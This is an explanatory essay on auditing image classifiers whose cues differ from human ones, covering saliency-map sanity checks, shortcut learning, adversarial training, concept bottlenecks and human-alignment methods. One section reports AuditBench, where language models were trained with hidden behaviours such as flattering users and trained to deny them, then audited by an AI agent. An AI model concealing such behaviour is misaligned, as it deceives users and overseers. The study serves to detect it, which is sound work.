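A network can encode information about race without using it to diagnose disease. For *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They froze each network and measured how well a new final layer could predict age, race or sex from the network's representation. In the five combinations of diagnosis and patient group they highlight, models that encoded more demographic information also had larger differences in error rates between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82. This makes it likely that the models used demographic information as a shortcut, but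 doesn't prove it, because other features of training could affect both measures.

Training methods designed to remove such shortcuts reduced the differences with little loss of accuracy, but they did so reliably only on images from the same source as the training data. The researchers also tested the models on X-rays from other sources, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five combinations, models that were fairer on the original X-rays tended to be less fair on the new ones. In three more, fairness on the original X-rays was only weakly correlated with fairness on the new ones, though the correlation was positive. One model trained at Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate there, but on X-rays from Boston the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

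Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest in new places, so developers can use this measure to choose a model before they have data from the place where it will be used. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, one of the lead researchers also advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. Models trained this way can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. A hospital's images also change over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on its original data set but 0.67 on a second one from the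 same institution, which extended almost a year later.

Equal error rates can also conflict with other goals. When Yang and colleagues compared models that identify healthy X-rays, those with more equal error rates across groups had larger differences in calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks match the actual share of patients affected. In the shadow example, a hospital could treat both patients' risks as equal so that both are investigated, but the second patient's predicted risk would then be too high. Even if the hospital has established that the cue is real, it has to decide which kind of error matters more for its patients.

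## Are models with non-human cues harder to audit?

An auditor has to find the cues a model uses, describe them, and judge when they will lead to mistakes. Non-human cues might make each task harder, because the auditor may overlook a pattern that people can't see, lack words for it once a tool has located it, and have no experience that suggests when it will fail. A model may be difficult in only some of these ways. The classifier that adds up 10,000 faint cues, for example, is easy to describe, but nobody can tell by looking at an input whether the sum has gone wrong.

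### Attribution maps that barely depend on the model

Auditors often use attribution maps to look for the cues a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. The researchers made maps for a trained network, then replaced its parameters with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output layer. A fully randomised network retains nothing from training, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially.

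Randomising the model's layers changed the maps that record how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the answer. It also changed the maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. It barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the answer back to the pixels but discards negative values on the way, or from a method that combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. In maps from integrated gradients, another common method, whether a pixel counted for or against the answer became random almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

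A second test used networks that had memorised shuffled training labels. On new images of handwritten digits, these networks did no better than chance, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. This failure is most misleading when a network uses non-human cues. The outline of a bird seems a sensible reason to answer "bird", so an auditor would conclude that the network uses the bird's shape even if it uses a faint pattern in the background.

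*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. The study used pictures containing more than one object and networks trained on labels that depended on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. But this version shows only that a method can pick out the right object, and a faint pattern may not belong to any visible object. The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier, whose maps changed when the parameters were randomised.

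### Cues the auditor does not suspect

Even when a map depends on the model, people using it may miss a misleading cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a misleading cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in only one class of images. They called a model flawed if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. In a normal model, each of the three cues did so less than 10% of the time.

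One study compared attribution maps using a similarity score that is close to zero for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with a tag, maps from a model that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. Maps from a normal model that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

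An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the flawed and normal models' maps had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the maps would not reveal the flaw. By their rule of thumb, scores below 0.4 mean weak resemblance, so most of the maps did differ. But an auditor usually has no normal model to compare against, and a difference alone doesn't show which model is flawed. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

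The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible misleading cues. Participants saw the classifier's predictions alone or with one type of explanation. One type, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies in advance. The table gives the median ratings.

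| | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. TCAV can't find a cue that nobody has thought of, because somebody must specify the concept first. Even without a warning, attribution maps and TCAV raised some doubt, lowering people's median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3 but leaving the normal model at 4. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown misleading cues. It proposes a common scale for comparing different types of explanation on this task.

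The main obstacle in these experiments was not knowing what to look for, as with the source tag on the horse pictures. The poor results for the blurred background suggest that inconspicuous cues are even harder to find.

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Some cues still baffle people after a tool has found them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest part of an image that a network needs to classify it. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels remained. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, that leaves about 51 scattered pixels.

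A network that classified 95.2% of whole photographs correctly got 94.8% right when given only a selected 5% of the pixels. When the 5% was chosen at random, it got 10.1%, no better than guessing. Four people who each saw 100 of the masked pictures averaged 19.2%, compared with about 94% for people who see whole photographs. On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, while the original network reached about 77.5% on whole pictures. The sufficient pixels were often near the borders. In a picture of a pizza, they showed mainly the edge of the plate and the table.

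An auditor can easily name a source tag on a horse photograph but has no obvious name for a set of 51 pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude, much as Ilyas and colleagues did, that a faithful explanation of such a model should look like nonsense. Adversarial training did not solve the problem, because an adversarially trained network also made confident decisions from a few meaningless pixels.

The experiment shows that the dots are enough for the network to classify a picture, but not that it relies on them when it sees the whole picture. The dots are also specific to one network. A second copy, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the same masked pictures correctly. Yet new networks trained on the dots reached about 95%, which Carter and colleagues take as proof that the dots are real patterns in the data. But which pixels survive the masking depends on the first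 network's answer, so a new network might instead learn to infer that answer from their positions.

The dots may still be useful to an auditor who can't describe them. The network needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on pictures it misclassified than on pictures it got right, even though it was less confident about the misclassified pictures to begin with. An unusually small set of sufficient pixels could therefore warn an auditor that an answer may be wrong.

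### Saying what a feature responds to

In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people saw examples that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then judged which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were usually right, but they did much worse in a harder version, run on two of the nine networks, in which the new photographs activated the unit slightly less extremely, at about the 99th percentile. Scores in this version fell close to chance when the examples were synthetic images. People could therefore recognise what activates a unit most, but they understood little of its ordinary behaviour.

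Zimmermann and colleagues also ranked the networks by how closely their decisions matched those of people. Units in the more human-like networks were no easier to interpret. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that human-like models are easier to describe. However, a unit may be hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things, even if the network's features are all familiar to people.

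Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a convolutional network and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could often use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong photograph. In the original study, people had scored 83% for the convolutional network and 80% for the transformer. The transformer's score was therefore about 26 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 points for the convolutional network.

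Their own study avoids this problem and uses sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features. Participants saw examples of a feature, with maps of where it responded. Some then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph, and others described it in their own words. The analysis covers 377 people and six vision transformers. Two learned from class labels, and the other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data and then adapt to many tasks.

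| Model | Score for clicking (chance = 50) | Agreement between people's descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with labels (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that these models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. The comparison may also favour the networks trained with labels, because those labels are people's names for the kinds of object in the test photographs. Accuracy did not significantly predict interpretability.

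The study also compared these scores with three measures of human alignment. Whether a model relied on the same image regions as people hardly correlated with the scores (0.14 for the clicking score), and neither did agreement about fine visual similarities. Agreement about broad groupings, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, had a correlation of 0.84 on one data set and 0.71 on another, though only the higher figure was statistically significant. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from six models and many comparisons.

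The strongest correlation, 0.91, was with how concentrated a feature's response was in one part of the picture. An unfamiliar cue in one small spot may therefore be easier to point to than a familiar one spread across the scene.

### Judging a model that uses familiar cues

Even a complete description in familiar terms doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a formula that added up either two or eight properties of an apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, but everyone saw the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

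People who saw the two-property formula were best at anticipating its predictions. They were no more likely than others to follow it on ordinary apartments, although most would have done better if they had. The researchers also showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the odd combination, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

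The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the mistake better than those in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

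These results are some evidence against Rudin's view that readable models let people catch mistakes, although the participants were ordinary members of the public who were not told to look for faults. The formula used only human cues, so the study shows that human cues are not enough for good oversight, but it doesn't show whether people would be worse at judging non-human ones. An unfamiliar cue might leave them with nothing to check, or it might make them more suspicious. The note about unusual apartments is promising because a program can flag unusual inputs without anyone understanding the model's cues.

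People can also overestimate how well they understand a model. Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet those descriptions agreed least with one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. An auditor with a convincing wrong description may stop looking because, unlike an auditor with no description, they don't know that something is missing.

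### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well a whole audit works by planting a flaw in a model and asking an investigator to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this with 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and had also been trained not to admit it. The investigator, an AI agent, made ten guesses after each investigation, and another language model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour.

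The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the suspect model. Its success rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined or changed the model's internal activity did less well. On one group of easier models, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%.

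Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

The agent sometimes failed even when it had useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it used some tools too little, had trouble separating signal from noise, or didn't turn what it saw into the right hypothesis. Finding evidence and describing what it means are therefore separate difficulties, even for flaws that fit into a short sentence. All 14 behaviours can be described that briefly, and the scoring requires a description because a judge can't match a guess against a flaw that nobody can state. The benchmark shows that familiar flaws are often hard to find, but in its present form it cannot include flaws too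 foreign for people to describe. Since every model has a planted behaviour, the success rate also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares how auditors perform the same task on two equally accurate models, one that uses human cues and one that does not. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of an auditor's difficulty comes from the cues and how much from poor tools, the model's size or the auditor's inattention.

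*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* has the design closest to a test of this question. One team trains two similar image networks, one of them on data that contain a hidden harmful behaviour. A second team then has to identify the compromised network with little or no information about the behaviour. The two networks perform almost equally well on harmless data, but they differ in whether they contain a flaw, not in whether their cues are human.

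The other studies each make only part of the comparison. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) used a conspicuous tag and a less conspicuous blur in the same kinds of image, but people can understand both cues. Colin and colleagues compared models with different degrees of human alignment, but the models also differed in training and accuracy, and the participants interpreted features instead of looking for faults.

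A direct test could use pictures of birds in which a visible cue, such as the beak, and a faint pixel pattern predict the species equally well. Researchers would train one network to rely on the beak and another on the pattern, then check that both are equally accurate and fail equally often on a set of new pictures. They would pair each with a reliable network and randomly assign each auditor to one pair. The auditor would try to identify the unreliable network, describe its cue, and predict which new pictures it would get wrong, with each task scored separately.

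Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 80% of auditors could pick the unreliable network when it used the beak, and 65% when it used the faint pattern. Researchers would need about 140 auditors for each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants for 16 combinations of model, warning and explanation.

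## Training models to use human cues

Ordinary training rewards any cue that predicts the label, so developers who want a model to use human cues have to design the training to favour them. They can train on altered images, penalise unwanted cues in the loss, make the network predict named concepts before it answers, or teach it which things people consider alike. All of these methods can make a model look more human on some measure, but it is harder to show that its cues have changed too.

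### Adversarial training as a preference for visible features

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most damaging permitted alteration of each image:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

θ is the network's parameters and L is its loss, while x, y, δ and Δ are defined as they were for robust features. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) treat this procedure as a prior, a preference about features that developers impose before training. If Δ contains only changes that people don't notice, the network has to ignore them too, which pushes it towards features that people might also use.

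The preference affects the network's gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the answer. The gradients of ordinary networks often look like noise, but those of adversarially trained networks tend to follow the visible object. The two-class model that Ilyas and colleagues solved exactly suggests why. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in direction A, where the variance is 1, and by 0.1 in direction B, where the variance is 0.01. The most accurate classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient therefore points mostly along B, although the classes differ mostly along A. If adversarial training in effect added 1 to both variances, the weights would be about 0.5 and 0.1, and the gradient would point mostly along A.

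Engstrom and colleagues showed the effect on whole images by altering one photograph until a network's representation of it matched that of a second. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked almost the same as the original, but with an adversarially trained one it came to resemble the second photograph. This resemblance appeared even when the researchers started from random noise, or when the second photograph showed a kind of object absent from training. They also altered images to activate one unit of the representation as strongly as possible. This mostly produced meaningless patterns with ordinary networks, but recognisable features such as stripes with adversarially trained ones. By stopping the process early, they could add stripes to a photograph without destroying its content.

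They used no extra technique to make these images look natural, so the recognisable patterns came from the network. But they judged most of the results by eye, and a recognisable feature isn't necessarily one that people use for the same task.

A stricter approach limits the network's sensitivity everywhere. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, studies 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does. If such a network answers "cat" for scores above zero and scores a picture 0.8, no change to the picture smaller than 0.8 can reverse the answer. Fel links this property to explanations that agree better with human reasoning.

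### The cost in accuracy

In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues reported that adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.13% to 57.90%. When attacks altered the photographs by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, the adversarially trained model classified 35.16% correctly, compared with 0.13% for the ordinary one. On the nine broad classes of restricted ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell less, from 98.01% to 92.39%.

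More recent networks lose less accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks published up to 2024 with ordinary networks of the same design. On ImageNet, the 30 robust networks were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate, ranging from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of very small pictures, the ten robust networks with an exact match lost 13.96 points on average. The true loss on ImageNet may be larger, because many of the ordinary networks' accuracies come from older training recipes that developers have since improved.

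### Robust cues that people don't use

A background is as visible as the object in front of it, so adversarial training has no reason to remove it. In fact, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can make networks rely on backgrounds more. Their explanation starts with a linear model that predicts y from the inputs x with weights θ. If an attacker can change the inputs by up to ε, the worst squared error is

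(|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε · ‖θ‖)²

so the attack acts as a penalty on the size of the weights. When the attacker's limit is a Euclidean length, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. Putting a weight of 1 on the object gives a length of 1, but splitting it equally between the object and a closely correlated background gives only 0.71. The model becomes harder to attack by using both. When the limit applies to each input separately, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. Splitting then helps only if the background varies on a larger scale than the object, because a smaller weight is enough.

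Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five image collections, and their results agreed with this analysis. The networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, especially after training against attacks limited by Euclidean length. This seems to conflict with the later comparison in which an adversarially trained network matched the ClickMe maps best, but that comparison looked at where a tiny change would matter, while several of Moayeri and colleagues' tests changed the whole background or broke its link with the label. Tests of the second kind are more informative for predicting failures in a new setting.

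Robust networks also divide images into categories differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four robust ImageNet networks in pairs. For each pair, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two networks gave different answers, usually with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two answers for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, but matched each network's answer only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

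The four networks' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because the networks in each pair disagreed and every person sided with one of them. A network with human categories would still have stood out, with about 86% agreement in the researchers' simulations, but none of the four did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often.

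Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly controls a network's answers only for images very close to the training photographs. They also accept that robust networks share some human sensitivities. In several experiments they cite, images that researchers had optimised to control such networks had similar effects on people.

### Penalising a known wrong cue

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposes penalising a model directly for using a cue that developers already know is wrong. For each training example, an annotator marks the parts of the input that should not matter. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus the squared gradient of the model's outputs with respect to the marked parts. Minimising this loss trains the network to classify correctly while becoming insensitive to those parts.

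One of their tests used handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network learned the shade and did badly on the test. Penalising the gradient at the square made the network learn the digit instead and restored most of the lost accuracy. When nobody has marked the wrong cue, the researchers suggested training several networks, penalising each for relying on the inputs that earlier ones used. An expert can then choose the network with the most sensible cues.

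This method would suit the source tag on the horse pictures, because anyone can draw a box around it. It is much less useful for faint patterns spread over a whole image, because the annotator would have to mark the animal too. Measured accuracy may also fall on a test set that still contains the shortcut, even though the model has improved.

A network can rely on a cue even when its gradient with respect to that cue is small. Suppose a unit receives a value t, which is 1 when a tag is present and −1 when it is absent, and outputs tanh(k · t), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With k = 1, the output switches between −0.76 and 0.76, and the slope at both points is 0.42. With k = 5, the output switches between almost exactly −1 and 1, but the slope is only 0.0009. The unit now responds more strongly to the tag, but a penalty on the gradient would be close to zero. Developers therefore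 need to test the trained network by removing the tag from pictures or pasting it into others, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

### The neural harmonizer

Instead of marking what a network should ignore, developers can show it what people use. After finding that agreement with human importance maps fell among the most accurate networks, Fel and colleagues developed a training method called the neural harmonizer. Its loss is

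L = L_class + λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term compares the network's map g, which is its gradient for an image, with the human map φ:

1. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks each map to the i-th of several scales. People click imprecisely, and the coarse scales reward a network for finding the right region even if the exact pixels differ.
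2. z rescales each map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so only the pattern matters.
3. The plus sign keeps only the positive values, which correspond to the most important areas.

The weight λ₁ sets how heavily training penalises disagreement with people. The human maps came from ClickMe, which covers fewer than one in six ImageNet training photographs. Training on the rest used only the classification loss. The researchers harmonised four networks. For the vision transformer (ViT), agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people, and the model classified 4% better than the same design trained without the human maps.

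In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) extended the method to 14 training runs with several penalty strengths. The table shows some of these runs.

| Network | Penalty strength | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 2 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
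| ConvNeXt Tiny | 3 | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 1 | 78.6% | 45.3% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 10 | 78.1% | 59.0% |

A stronger penalty made MaxViT agree much more with the human maps and lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. Network design also seems to matter a great deal, since the ViT and the ResNet-50 learned from the same human maps but reached very different levels of agreement. Even 72.6% corresponds to a raw correlation of only about 0.48, because the percentage is relative to the 0.66 correlation between people's own maps.

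The claim that harmonising doesn't reduce accuracy rests on Fel and colleagues' comparison of networks trained with the same fairly short recipe. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reported 82.1% accuracy for the Tiny version after longer training, about six points above the harmonised version. Harmonised networks might also improve with longer training, but these results don't show whether they would match unharmonised networks trained for as long.

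Some evidence suggests that the harmonizer changes more than the maps. In the timed experiment where people decided whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal, harmonised networks, particularly the ViT, became more like people in how their accuracy improved as more of the important pixels appeared, although the loss did not train them to do this. The ViT's attention maps, which show how it combines information from different parts of the picture, were no closer to the human maps, with a correlation of 0.38 after harmonising and 0.393 without it. Fel and colleagues infer that the method changes how the network turns visual information into a decision, rather than where it directs its attention.

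Linsley and colleagues studied which parts of a picture an attacker has to alter. In harmonised networks, successful attacks concentrated on features such as a monkey's face, while attacks on other networks also affected the surroundings. A harmonised ResNet-50 was also 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained one, although smaller changes could mislead it (an average length of 14.69, compared with 23.95). But the attacks follow the network's gradient, and the harmonizer trains that gradient to match the human maps, so this is a weaker test of which cues the network uses than the experiment with hidden pictures. The two studies also share several researchers.

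The method needs enough human maps. Linsley and colleagues did not try to harmonise networks trained on other image collections, because ClickMe covers only part of ImageNet. Fel and colleagues thought a model like CLIP might need more maps, and Linsley and colleagues suggest generating them automatically. A network would then learn from another model's prediction of what people would mark.

### Named concepts and leakage

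A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried this on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained the two stages separately or together. In joint training, the loss is the error in the final answer plus the error in the concepts multiplied by a chosen weight.

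In the bird task, an ordinary network was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 80.1% for a jointly trained bottleneck and 76.0% for one with independently trained stages. In the knee task, which was to predict a radiologist's severity grade, the bottleneck was at least as accurate as the ordinary network. A doctor can also correct one of the bottleneck's concepts and see the answer change. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

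This comes closer than an attribution map to the readable models that Rudin wants, if the concept scores mean what their names suggest. Suppose two species share all the named attributes, including red wings. During joint training, the first stage might learn to score "red wings" as 0.92 for one species and 0.98 for the other. A person reads both scores as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to identify the species. Researchers call this leakage. If a user corrects 0.92 to 1, the answer could switch to the other species, even though both have red wings.

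In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage by training a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. For any other digit, the right value for both concepts is "no", so a model that used only the named information would have to guess. Their model did clearly better than chance. Rounding every concept score to yes or no blocks this route for leakage, but it also discards the model's legitimate uncertainty about a concept.

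Even a score without leakage may rest on a non-human cue. A network could recognise "red wings" from a faint pixel pattern or from the kind of branch such birds usually sit on. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used attribution maps to examine the first stage and found that concept predictions often did not depend on the part of the image the concept describes. The bottleneck restricts the final step to named concepts, but the cues used to predict each concept remain as hard to check as in any other network.

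### Learning which things people consider alike

People can pick the odd one out of three objects without naming a concept or marking a pixel. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used such judgements to retrain large vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in Nature. They did this because people organise objects at several levels, from fine distinctions to broad ones such as living or not living, and the models' representations did not capture all of these levels.

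A standard way to connect a representation with such judgements is to measure the similarity s of each pair of images and convert it into a probability. The predicted chance that people find images a and b most alike, leaving c as the odd one out, is

exp(s_ab) / (exp(s_ab) + exp(s_ac) + exp(s_bc))

With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 67%. Training adjusts the representation until the probabilities match people's choices. Human judgements are too scarce to retrain a large model directly, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a teacher model to them. They then used the teacher to generate human-like similarities for many more images, and fine-tuned other models on these.

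The retrained models agreed more closely with people at several levels, including on new judgements collected for the study, and also reflected how uncertain people were. They also did better on a range of other tasks, including learning from few examples and classifying images that differed from the training data. One reason that greater human alignment came with greater usefulness here may be that the method reorganises what a capable model has already learned, whereas adversarial training rules out a whole class of features.

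The models' better performance on unfamiliar images suggests that they rely less on some shortcuts. But we can't tell from similarity judgements which cues replaced those shortcuts, as in the example of the cows on grass and the camels on sand.

### When people are a poor guide

Human cues have an advantage on ImageNet because people also assigned the labels. A photograph is labelled "terrier" because someone recognised a terrier in it. Radiologists likewise assigned the severity grades in the knee study, which may explain why restricting the model to features that radiologists look for did not reduce its performance. Human cues may be incomplete or biased when the correct answer is an outcome that nobody assigned by looking at the image.

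In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for this from the same large collection of knee X-rays. Black patients reported more knee pain than other patients, and radiologists' severity grades accounted for only 9% of the gap. The researchers trained a network to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologists' grades, and its predictions accounted for 43% of the gap. The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of painful disease that the usual grading misses, especially in patients who already receive less treatment. Since networks can also infer race from X-rays, doctors would need to confirm that the extra signal reflects knee disease rather than race.

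A bottleneck limited to the features used for grading could reproduce this gap while giving doctors an explanation that looks reasonable. Fel and colleagues hope that human strategies will correct the biases that networks pick up from their data, which is plausible for backgrounds and source tags. But their experiments used everyday objects, which people recognise very well, so they don't show what happens when the human maps are wrong.

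The same applies to models that outperform people. Training the colorectal cancer model to agree with the features that pathologists routinely record would probably have removed much of what it had found. Developers can estimate this loss by training a network with and without the constraint and comparing both versions' predictions with patients' outcomes at several hospitals. If the unconstrained network predicts better only at the hospitals that supplied its training data, the extra cues are probably artefacts. If it predicts better everywhere, the cues may be worth keeping, but people would still need a way to oversee their use.

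## Can people learn the machine's cues?

Training a model to use human cues can discard information that people would rather keep. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and teach people what it has learned. Pathologists, for example, learned to score the tumour cells next to fat. Researchers have also tried to teach eye doctors a difference they had never noticed, and to teach chess grandmasters ideas that conflict with the usual principles of good play.

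### Telling men's eyes from women's

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors could see no difference between men's and women's retinas. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Another network has since reached an AUC of 0.93.

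Part of the difference between men's and women's eyes could be measured without a neural network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a formula that combines known clinical measurements, such as the angles of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Women's discs, for example, were more oval. The formula distinguished young men from young women with an AUC of 0.779, well below the networks' scores, though the studies examined different groups of people.

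Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) looked for further differences and then tried to teach them to people in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, 2023), an early account of the work, describes adapting an existing image network to the task with 4,746 photographs, then using explanation methods to work out what it might be relying on. The team turned these clues into hypotheses that anyone could check by measuring photographs.

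According to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference abstract on the study, the team tested nine hypotheses on new photographs and confirmed five. Men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and junctions, a larger vessel area in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker region around the optic disc. If all nine hypotheses had been false, tests at the usual 5% significance level would have confirmed fewer than one on average. But four of the five findings concern the vessels and probably overlap, since longer vessels tend to have more branches and cover more of the retina.

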